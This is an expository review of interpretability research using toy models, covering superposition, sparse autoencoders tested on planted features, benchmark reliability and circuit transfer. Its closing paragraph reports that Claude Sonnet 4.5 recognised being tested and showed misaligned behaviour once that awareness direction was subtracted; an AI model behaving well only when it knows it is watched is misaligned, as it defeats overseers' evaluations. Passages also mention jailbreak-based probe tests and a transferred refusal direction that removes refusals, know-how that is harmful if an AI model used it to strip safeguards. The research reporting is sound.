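Some of the toy model's training behaviour may come from its small size. Two-dimensional networks were so hard to train that the team had to fit each one several times and keep the best. In a later toy model trained on a limited number of examples, the team found behaviour they couldn't explain and feared was a counterexample to their whole framework. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) reported that it was mostly an optimisation failure caused by the low number of dimensions. The team expected such failures to be much less common in realistic models.

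### Words that occur together

Expectations about the geometry of features have needed the biggest correction. Features are independent in the toy model's main experiments, but those in real text are often correlated. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. In language models, researchers have found clusters of related features, and Engels and colleagues described circles of months and weekdays. These models don't seem to arrange their features in the toy model's pentagons and tetrahedrons.

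*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) shows how correlations can produce these patterns. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network has to store them in one dimension. If it stores them in opposite directions, they always cancel out and the network loses both. If both weights are 1/√2, the network's output for each word is the average of the two, which is always right. Half of each output comes from the word itself and half from interference. McGrath's "confused feature" solution has the same weights, and it is a poor compromise for independent features but works perfectly here.

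To study this with realistic correlations, the team kept the 2022 autoencoder but changed its data. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages. The features are thus words that co-occur as they do in real text, and the researchers still know exactly what each feature is.

With 200 dimensions, related words such as verbs, names and sports terms formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay. This makes sense because 10,000 separate directions take much more total weight than directions shared by related words.

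The directions for the months formed a circle that reflected how often the months appear together. January, for example, appears more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to the winter months, so "December" increased the network's output for "Christmas". If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out. A linear decoder could explain 98% of the variance in the months, so the network barely needed the ReLU to separate them.

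Interference from other words could even provide most of a word's reconstructed value. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it very poorly. It did much better on real passages containing the word, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of them. The ReLU and a negative bias still helped by preventing the network from outputting "Beatles" whenever a passage mentioned similar topics.

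Elhage and colleagues studied correlated features in 2022. Their networks tended to put these features at right angles, placed them side by side if there wasn't enough room, and merged them if there was even less. But the study used simple groups of features that always appeared together or never did. Real text has broader patterns that run through many words, and networks benefit from organising whole regions of the space around them.

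Prieto and colleagues still found opposite pairs when they trained small networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10 they used opposite pairs, and with 12 they gave every feature its own dimension. In one of the larger networks, a linear decoder could read the 522 most common words well, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. A single network can therefore use helpful interference for some features and filter out harmful interference for others.

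This is still a toy model, and a bag of words is far simpler than a language model's activations. It shows that correlations are enough to produce clusters and circles like those in language models, but not that correlations cause them there.

### Two reasons for sharing dimensions

Ivanov and colleagues similarly distinguish incidental from structural interference. A model might represent marine biology and abstract algebra in the same dimensions only because texts rarely mention both. This interference is incidental, and a researcher would want to separate the two topics. Interference between weekdays may be structural, because they share dimensions that represent their order. A researcher who splits them into seven unrelated directions loses that order.

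The arrangement of the features alone can't show which kind of interference is present. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with the features rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. The first three form a triangle, and the other two form an opposite pair at right angles to it. But the 2022 toy model produced the same arrangement from five unrelated features.

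Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing a shape with how often its features occur together. Their circle of months matches how often the months occur together in Wikipedia. Co-occurrence can't explain the circle of numbers in a modular-addition network, because every pair of numbers appears equally often. That network forms the circle because its calculation requires sines and cosines.

Language models are harder to diagnose because both causes can operate at once. For example, months follow a cyclic pattern in text, and a model also has to answer questions about them. Ivanov and colleagues' proof doesn't show which cause is responsible, since it assumes that features use up all the available dimensions, which they have confirmed only in toy models. Even if a month circle comes entirely from co-occurrence, a model could still use it in calculations.

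## Planted answers as tests of interpretability methods

The 2022 toy model showed how a network can pack many features into few dimensions. Interpretability researchers want to recover the features from the activations, and their most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). There is no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's results against, so researchers also test SAEs on data built from features they chose, and count how many of these planted features the SAE finds.

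### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes, the encoder computes each number as

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

and the decoder adds up a set of directions, each multiplied by its number:

x′ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each entry in the list is called a latent, which distinguishes it from a true feature. The direction dᵢ is the SAE's estimate of one feature's direction, and fᵢ is how active that feature seems to be. Training minimises

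‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ without changing the reconstruction.

Sparsity matters because it makes the features detectable in the data. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* presents this as a guessing game. One player secretly chooses three features in three-dimensional space, and the other sees only points that combine two of them at a time. If the features are the three axes, all the points lie on three planes. These planes meet along three lines, which are the features.

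But neither term of the loss depends on the true features. An SAE could in principle reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions.

### From planted features to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover features planted in synthetic data. They drew random feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and generated data in which only a few features were active at once. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each true feature, they found the autoencoder latent with the most similar direction, then averaged these similarities.

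The SAE recovered the planted features almost completely, to the "slight surprise" of the team, who had thought it might find wrong directions that still reconstructed the data well. It worked with penalties across almost a tenfold range and with up to eight times as many latents as true features. But when the penalty was too low, reconstruction error was low and recovery was poor, as the team had feared. They warned that reconstruction error alone can't show whether an SAE has found the right features.

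They then tried the method on a small six-layer language model. The results differed enough from the toy model's that the researchers called for further experiments. A later replication of the toy model work, *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, described the original method as working on simulated data but running into difficulties on real models.

Even so, optimism about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a scalable method without human labels could resolve superposition in language models. Anthropic's researchers used SAEs on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and reported results from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, in May 2024. The largest of their three SAEs had about 34 million latents. One latent was active for both text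 about the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

These SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on a typical token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The team acknowledged having no gold standard for SAE quality and used the training loss as a rough substitute. It also checked that individual latents responded to what their labels described and changed the model's behaviour as expected. These checks can show that a latent is meaningful, but not that the SAE has found the right set of latents.

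### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder version of the planted-feature test. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and made about 20 of them active in each example. They also matched every SAE to the planted features by giving it exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Nobody could do this for a language model, because the true numbers aren't known.

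They compared four designs that control sparsity without the simple penalty above:

- **TopK** keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK** does the same across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each latent.
- **Matryoshka** also requires shorter lists, taken from the start of the full list, to reconstruct the input on their own. This encourages the SAE to put general concepts first.

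When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By that measure, BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%. The team suggested that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

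In a more realistic version, the probability that a feature was active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7–9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common features.

The feature frequencies help explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering the features so poorly. In this data, the most common 9% of features account for almost 60% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of it by learning only those. By the same calculation, the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK's score is therefore better than it looks for describing typical activations, but less reassuring for finding a rare, dangerous feature.

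### Why earlier toys looked easier

Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests typically had about two planted features per dimension, whereas theirs had 32. SAEs for language models often have at least 32 latents per activation dimension.

A rough calculation shows why the ratio matters. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.1, positive or negative. If 20 features are active with strength 1, their overlaps with an inactive feature add up to a false reading, typically about 0.45 in size. About 1.3% of inactive features will get a false reading of 1 or more, at least as high as the reading of a feature that is active alone. That is about two false candidates per example with 200 features, but about 40 with 3,200, twice the number of active features.

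More features therefore make the puzzle much harder, but TopK's near-perfect score shows it was still solvable when features were equally common. The two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, including the type of SAE, so the ratio may not explain the whole difference.

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores for SAEs on real models show that the SAEs have learned the right features. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then trained versions in which part of the SAE was random. If the scores measure learned features, the partly random SAEs should score much worse.

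One version had fixed random decoder directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the model's activations. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, training could adjust the decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The probing score measures how well a single latent can classify texts, for example by topic or language, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score comes from a benchmark called RAVEL. Researchers might swap latents to make a model place Paris in Japan, and check that it still gives French as the language people speak there. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents:

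| SAE | Gemma variance explained | Gemma probing | Gemma editing | Llama variance explained | Llama probing | Llama editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

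The team also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. These predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed near its random starting values.

The paper's claim that its baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The headline figures take the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines did equally well. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy.

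The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this SAE could learn a good deal about the features. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score in Gemma fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so the team's main point, that high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, still holds.

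In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already found a related problem. SAE scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

TopK's advantage on planted features did not appear in Gemma, where partly random versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple toy model. They may be right, but they relied on the same scores they had just shown to be unreliable. TopK could be better at finding Gemma's features even if those scores don't reflect it.

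### Planted data that look more like language

Real features are related and depend on one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds such relationships into a larger benchmark, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together. Most belong to hierarchies, so, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active at once. About 34 features are active in a typical example.

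The benchmark reproduces several problems that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations relatively poorly, but their latents matched the planted features best. Those latents still detected the features with an F1 score of only about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple probes trained with the correct labels. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

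Another design, Matching Pursuit, chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the data best, but its latents were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its latents got worse. Matching Pursuit was apparently using accidental overlaps between features to fit the data. Researchers could not have seen this in a language model, because they can't control the overlap or check the latents there.

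These parallels make the benchmark more credible than earlier toy models, but its designers knew which problems they wanted to reproduce. They also gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so each feature could not have its own latent. They defend this as realistic because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

The ranking of designs isn't settled even on this benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst among their four designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best among their five, which did not include TopK. The teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. So even when the answer is known, researchers still need to agree on how to train and score the SAEs.

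### Testing the tests

Planted features can also show whether the scores researchers use on language models are reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built a perfect one directly from the 4,096 most common planted features.

One score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example that all doctors are men. Researchers remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. At its usual setting, this score ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When researchers removed 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. A related score, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with latent quality at its usual setting. On Gemma-2-2B,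 with 500 latents removed, both scores fell over the course of training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Probing did much better. With 16 latents per probe, its scores had a correlation with the true quality of the SAE's directions of 0.49 for single planted features and over 0.8 for combinations of them. But accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every SAE, including those whose directions matched the planted ones only moderately well, so it is of little use for choosing between good SAEs.

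Chanin could not check the editing score or the automatic descriptions this way, because planted features have no meaning for a language model to describe. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines came closest to the trained SAEs on these two scores. The audit also relies on a benchmark that Chanin helped design, so it shares any unrealistic assumptions in that benchmark.

Researchers can also check SAEs without a known answer by testing whether two of them find the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with full SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, many of the usual scores were already close to those of the full SAE, but in Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of one SAE's latents closely matched those of the full version. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

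### Board games

Board games are a middle ground between planted features and language. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs on Othello and chess positions in 2024, as Chanin describes. Because the rules determine what is on every square, a researcher can check whether any latent is active exactly when, for example, there is a knight on F3.

This is more realistic than using random directions, because the network learns its own representation, but the ground truth is less complete. Othello-GPT stores discs as "mine" and "theirs", so a test that looked only for black and white discs could fail an SAE that had found the network's actual features. A network may also represent things that a list of squares leaves out, such as which moves are good.

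### Practical tasks

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to avoid the problem of ground truth by testing whether SAEs were useful. They trained probes to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, and tested them on new kinds of prompt, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They expected probes that used only a few SAE latents to generalise well, because these probes would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

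Linear probes on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe using one SAE latent could not fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, a probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

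An SAE could find the model's true features and still lack a latent for harmful intent, if the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single feature. That might explain one poor result, but other teams also had disappointing results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could not consistently improve on simpler methods by adding SAE probes to them. They wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative to compare with.

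Smith and colleagues made research on improving SAEs a lower priority but did not abandon the tool. For example, it had helped them find misleading formatting differences in their own dataset, a use that doesn't require a complete or correct list of features.

### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can plant a whole computation as well as a list of features. Tracr does this by compiling transformers, but their weights look very unlike those of a trained network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes how another benchmark, InterpBench, narrows this gap. Its designers train a new transformer to match the compiled one, both in its outputs and in how those outputs change when researchers swap activations between inputs. They penalise any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. The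 new transformer has more natural weights, and its circuit is still known.

Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks to test whether AI agents can explain circuits. The agents were given each circuit's components and had to work out what each one did. The best agent chose the correct role from five broad options for 79% of components, while always guessing the most common role would have been right for 44%. Its written descriptions were much weaker, scoring 0.58 out of 1.

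Planted circuits avoid the risk that an agent repeats an answer it has read in a published paper instead of working it out, as it could with a famous circuit. But most of the planted circuits were tiny, averaging about two components, so the team also tried a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. One agent correctly described 8 of its 10 components, judged against an earlier human analysis. This is encouraging, but it is a single circuit, and the human analysis is not known to be correct the way a planted answer is.

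An explanation that matches a model on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed this with transformers that learned to close nested brackets. To explain how an attention head works, researchers often keep only the few dimensions of its queries and keys that vary most. When the team kept four dimensions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

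Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. The team made a head attend only to its highest-scoring token instead of spreading its attention. This version was slightly more accurate than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

Small transformers trained on Java code showed a similar problem. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced the model's agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other programming languages. No such gap appeared for more deeply nested Java, so the failure isn't universal. But a planted test would miss this problem if it used the same kind of data to find an explanation and to check it.

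### Necessary or sufficient?

Passing a test with a planted answer is not enough to make a method trustworthy. Conjecture's sparse autoencoder (SAE) passed its test in 2022, but three newer SAE designs later failed a harder one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include in the planted data.

SynthSAEBench argues that an SAE that fails on its benchmark has little hope of working in a language model. In the benchmark, every feature is a direction and every activation is a sum of features, as SAE designers assume. These assumptions may not hold in a language model.

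This is a good argument as long as the planted problem is no harder than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues assume that correlations between features would only have made their test harder. But in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, correlated words shared directions in ways that improved reconstruction. A method that used such patterns could do well on text and fail on independent random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to guess how many features to plant and how strongly to relate them, because nobody knows these numbers for a language model.

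Whether a planted test is necessary also depends on what a researcher wants from the method. If someone claims that an SAE lists a model's true features, failure on planted features is serious evidence against the claim. Such a failure matters much less to someone who is using the SAE to find mistakes in a dataset and can check each suggestion by hand.

Planted tests also assume that there is a correct list of features to find. Smith and colleagues doubt that SAEs find a model's true concepts, and are unsure whether such concepts exist. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on enough data will find the same latents, but only by assuming that all the best solutions contain the same features. If a language model's activations can be divided into features equally well in several ways, two SAEs could find different features without either being wrong, and no experiment with planted features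 could reveal this.

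## What transferred, what misled and why

Each of the seven toy models led people to expect something of language models. For each case, the table lists one written expectation and the largest model in the tests described so far. The brackets show whether the expectation is about representations, algorithms, learning or methods.

| Case | Finding in the toy | Written expectation | Largest model tested | Result |
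|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only transformers | Induction heads continue repeated sequences | They might do most in-context learning in large models (algorithms) | 13 billion parameters; 7 billion with ablations | The heads exist, but few-shot learning relies more on other heads |
| Modular addition | Numbers sit on circles | If networks share features, findings from small ones will transfer (representations) | Llama-3.1-8B | It has circles too, with periods that suit base 10 |
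| Calendar sums | Networks add by adding angles | Models move around a circle of months (algorithms) | Llama-3.1-8B | It adds in base 10, then converts the total to a month |
| Grokking | Hidden progress comes before a sudden jump | Measures of hidden progress could help predict new abilities (learning) | OLMoE, 7 billion parameters | Delays appear only under a changed definition, with no proven early warning |
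| Othello | Probes can read the board | Language models build world models (representations) | Llama-2 for decoding; GPT-4 for behaviour | Places and dates are decodable, but evidence of coherence is weak |
| Small autoencoders | Networks store more features than dimensions | Superposition will probably generalise, its geometry less surely (representations) | About 70 billion parameters, for token directions | Directions overlap as predicted, but don't seem to form the toy's shapes |
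| Planted features | Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover them | SAEs can resolve superposition in language models (methods) | Claude 3 Sonnet, size not public | Many latents are meaningful, but nobody can show that they are the right set |

Some of these expectations are better documented than others. Elhage and colleagues sorted their superposition results into those likely to transfer and those that were uncertain, three years before the scaling test. The paper that made the claim about SAEs had already tried them on language models. Feucht and colleagues stated and refuted the calendar hypothesis in the same paper, although Engels and colleagues had written a similar hypothesis two years earlier.

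### Claims about what exists

Toy-model claims about what a model contains have held up better in large models than other claims. Language models have induction heads and Fourier features, and their token directions overlap about as much as the toy model of superposition implies. Claims about algorithms, learning and methods have mostly failed or needed heavy qualification.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because existence is easier to establish. Showing that a model contains induction heads only requires finding a few of them, while showing that it adds months by rotation requires ruling out every other way of getting from August to February. Existence claims also tend to be vague. Nobody had said which periods a language model's circles should have, so periods of 2, 5 and 10 counted as a success. A stricter forecast, that the frequencies would vary between training runs as they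 do in the toy model, would have looked much worse.

Several results don't fit the pattern. The pentagons and tetrahedrons seen in small autoencoders have not turned up in language models, even though the claim was about what exists. The claim that induction heads form abruptly was about learning, but it held in models with 13 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B does add angles, so even the failed calendar hypothesis was partly right about the algorithm. Induction heads are also hard to classify, because an induction head is a component defined by what it does.

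The mechanism's location in the model may also matter. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity of activations between language models, on a scale where 1 means that two models arrange their inputs in the same way. The score was 0.875 in the layers before the models settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper infers that findings about induction heads and factual recall should generalise across architectures, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. This is plausible, but similar activations are weak evidence of similar computation. For example, Llama represents the months in a circle much like the one in a modular-addition network, but the two networks calculate differently.

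*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) gives more direct evidence that representations carry over between language models. It describes moving directions and a probe between 11 open models. A refusal direction taken from another model removed most of the refusals that the target model's own direction removed. But when researchers fitted a map between two models on one kind of text, it was of little use for a tool that read another kind. The study did not test SAE features or circuits.

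*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports partial success in using a smaller model's circuit to predict a larger one's. The method worked best between models of similar size in the same family, especially from a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, and less well over larger gaps. A one-layer network trained on sums differs from a language model much more than those two Llama models differ from each other.

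### One task, nothing to reuse

Llama-3.1-8B learned ordinary addition because sums are common in text, and it reuses that mechanism to answer calendar questions. A network trained only on addition modulo 113 has no such mechanism to reuse. Feucht and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that Llama can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, the kind of task the toy network was trained on, even though it answers many calendar questions correctly.

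The reuse also shows up in the errors. When the team patched calendar questions into plain sums, some answers came out exactly 100 too high. They suggested that this happens because totals in calendar questions are always small, so the model never has to represent the hundreds.

The toy's simple data caused the error, so a bigger network would not have helped. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained only on ordinary sums had the full architecture of GPT-2-XL, but it still lacked the Fourier features of the pretrained model. *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* counts anything short of complex data in a complex network as a toy, so a model can be a toy because of its data, its network or both.

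### Independent features, no useful correlation

Simple data also misled researchers about superposition. When features are independent, interference can only be noise, and a network does best to keep it small. Prieto and colleagues show what changes when features are correlated. Leaving out the bias and the ReLU, the autoencoder's reading of feature i is

x′ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ,

where the first term comes from the feature itself and the second is interference. Suppose the features are so correlated that the data vary in only m directions, and the network has m dimensions. The best linear network then reconstructs every input exactly (measured from its average), so the interference must equal

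(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.

The interference from other features is proportional to a feature's true value and supplies whatever the feature's own direction leaves out. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words as features and 1,000 dimensions, they average 0.1, so about nine-tenths of a typical word's value would come from other words. Giving every word a direction of length 1 and filtering out the interference would take ten times as much total squared weight, which weight decay discourages. Real text is only roughly this regular, so the ReLU still filters out some interference.

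Tests of methods can go wrong in the same way. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) planted correlated features whose directions were all at right angles, which should be about the easiest case for an SAE. SAEs with too few active latents still mixed the correlated features together, a failure that an experiment with independent features would have missed.

### A known answer tells the analyst when to stop

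Because researchers knew the true state of the Othello board, they could see that the first linear probes were missing information and that relabelling the discs as "mine" and "theirs" fixed the problem. With a language model, a probe that performs poorly might mean that the researcher has the wrong concept, that the labels are poor or that the model doesn't represent the property at all. When analysts can't tell which, they tend to stop once they have a plausible explanation.

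A neural network can have several plausible interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a proof that a circuit can fit many algorithms and that many circuits can fit the same algorithm.

Toy models can also lead an analyst to stop too early, since knowing the right outputs is not the same as knowing the mechanism. In 2023 an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, described being able to settle whether a statement about a network is true as an "epistemic foundation". The disputes over modular addition and group operations suggest that settling such questions is harder than it sounds, even in tiny networks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still presents the Clock as the established mechanism for modular addition, and builds a bilingual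 version of the toy on it.

### Five ways to be the same

A claim that a mechanism "transfers" leaves open what has to stay the same. Trott proposes five possible axes, borrowing the idea from neurophysiologists, who compare cells across animals by their function, connections, timing and so on. Here they are for induction heads:

| Axis | What would have to match | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
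| Functional | The job the component does | Strong, judged by behaviour on repeated tokens |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | Strong, within the first few billion tokens |
| Positional | Where it sits | Similar relative depth at best |
| Relational | Which components it works with | Usually a previous-token head |
| Configurational | Its geometry in the weights or activations | Trott cites none |

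Trott counts the relational axis as satisfied by definition, since an induction circuit consists of an induction head and a previous-token head. But Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour, and saw signs in GPT-2 of induction heads paired with something other than a previous-token head. The axis is informative only if a model can fail to satisfy it, so it seems better to treat it as an open question for each model.

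Trott also suggests why induction heads transferred so well. Their function concerns tokens, which are what the model works with, and it directly helps predict the next one. Researchers did not find them by looking for a human concept. A rotating calendar is less likely to transfer by this standard.

Sun and Toneva approach sameness from another direction. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other, and they test for this without first having to describe either algorithm. They take models A and B and make variants of each by altering components that don't matter for the task. Then they check whether A is closer to its own variant than to B, and the same for B. If s counts how often a model is closer to its own variant over n rounds, the score is

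1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B work the same way, each check should come out each way about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

To test the score, the team wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Transformers with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Mechanisms can therefore be more or less similar, and it might be better to think about the Clock and the Pizza this way than to argue over whether they are one algorithm or two.

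The team then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and only 0.13 between the two. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent, so for this task it may be enough to interpret the small one. However, this saves less work than it seems to, because Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found in these models to make their variants. They also did not compare a toy model with a language model.

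### 432 parameters

Even very small networks can be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. They do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters as fully, but failed.

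ARC sets an unusually strict standard for explaining a network. The explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. ARC then counts, in bits, the surprising facts the explanation took from the weights. For a network with 10 parameters that compares two numbers, the researchers checked ten signs and four sizes (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits) and confirmed two near-equalities to about one part in 2,000 (22 bits). The total of 40 bits is plausibly about how much selection training had to do, which would leave nothing important to explain. With this standard, ARC is trying to let analysts judge when an explanation is complete without giving them the answer.

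The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out 9 gives a maximum of 7, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. Comparing these maximums gives the position of the largest number and the value of the second largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own, and 11 of its 16 neurons remained largely unexplained.

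This might have passed as a success by the looser standards common in the field. ARC argues that fully understanding such networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That seems right as an argument about the power of current methods, but it doesn't follow that a language model would find the second-largest number the way these networks do.

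### What toys are for

In 2022, Nanda argued for studying toy language models, which have only a few layers but train on ordinary text, partly because induction heads had been discovered in one. But in a later interview, he said some researchers write detailed proposals about toy models with no step for checking real ones, and called this a crucial mistake.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described his Google DeepMind team's move away from complete reverse-engineering towards problems with measurable results in current models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves toy models and GPT-2 Small off its list of good places to start exploring, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It says such projects can still be excellent if they have a convincing purpose and a test.

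Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests but had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The example supports the pragmatic case, but it depends on concepts having directions, an expectation that toy models helped make familiar.

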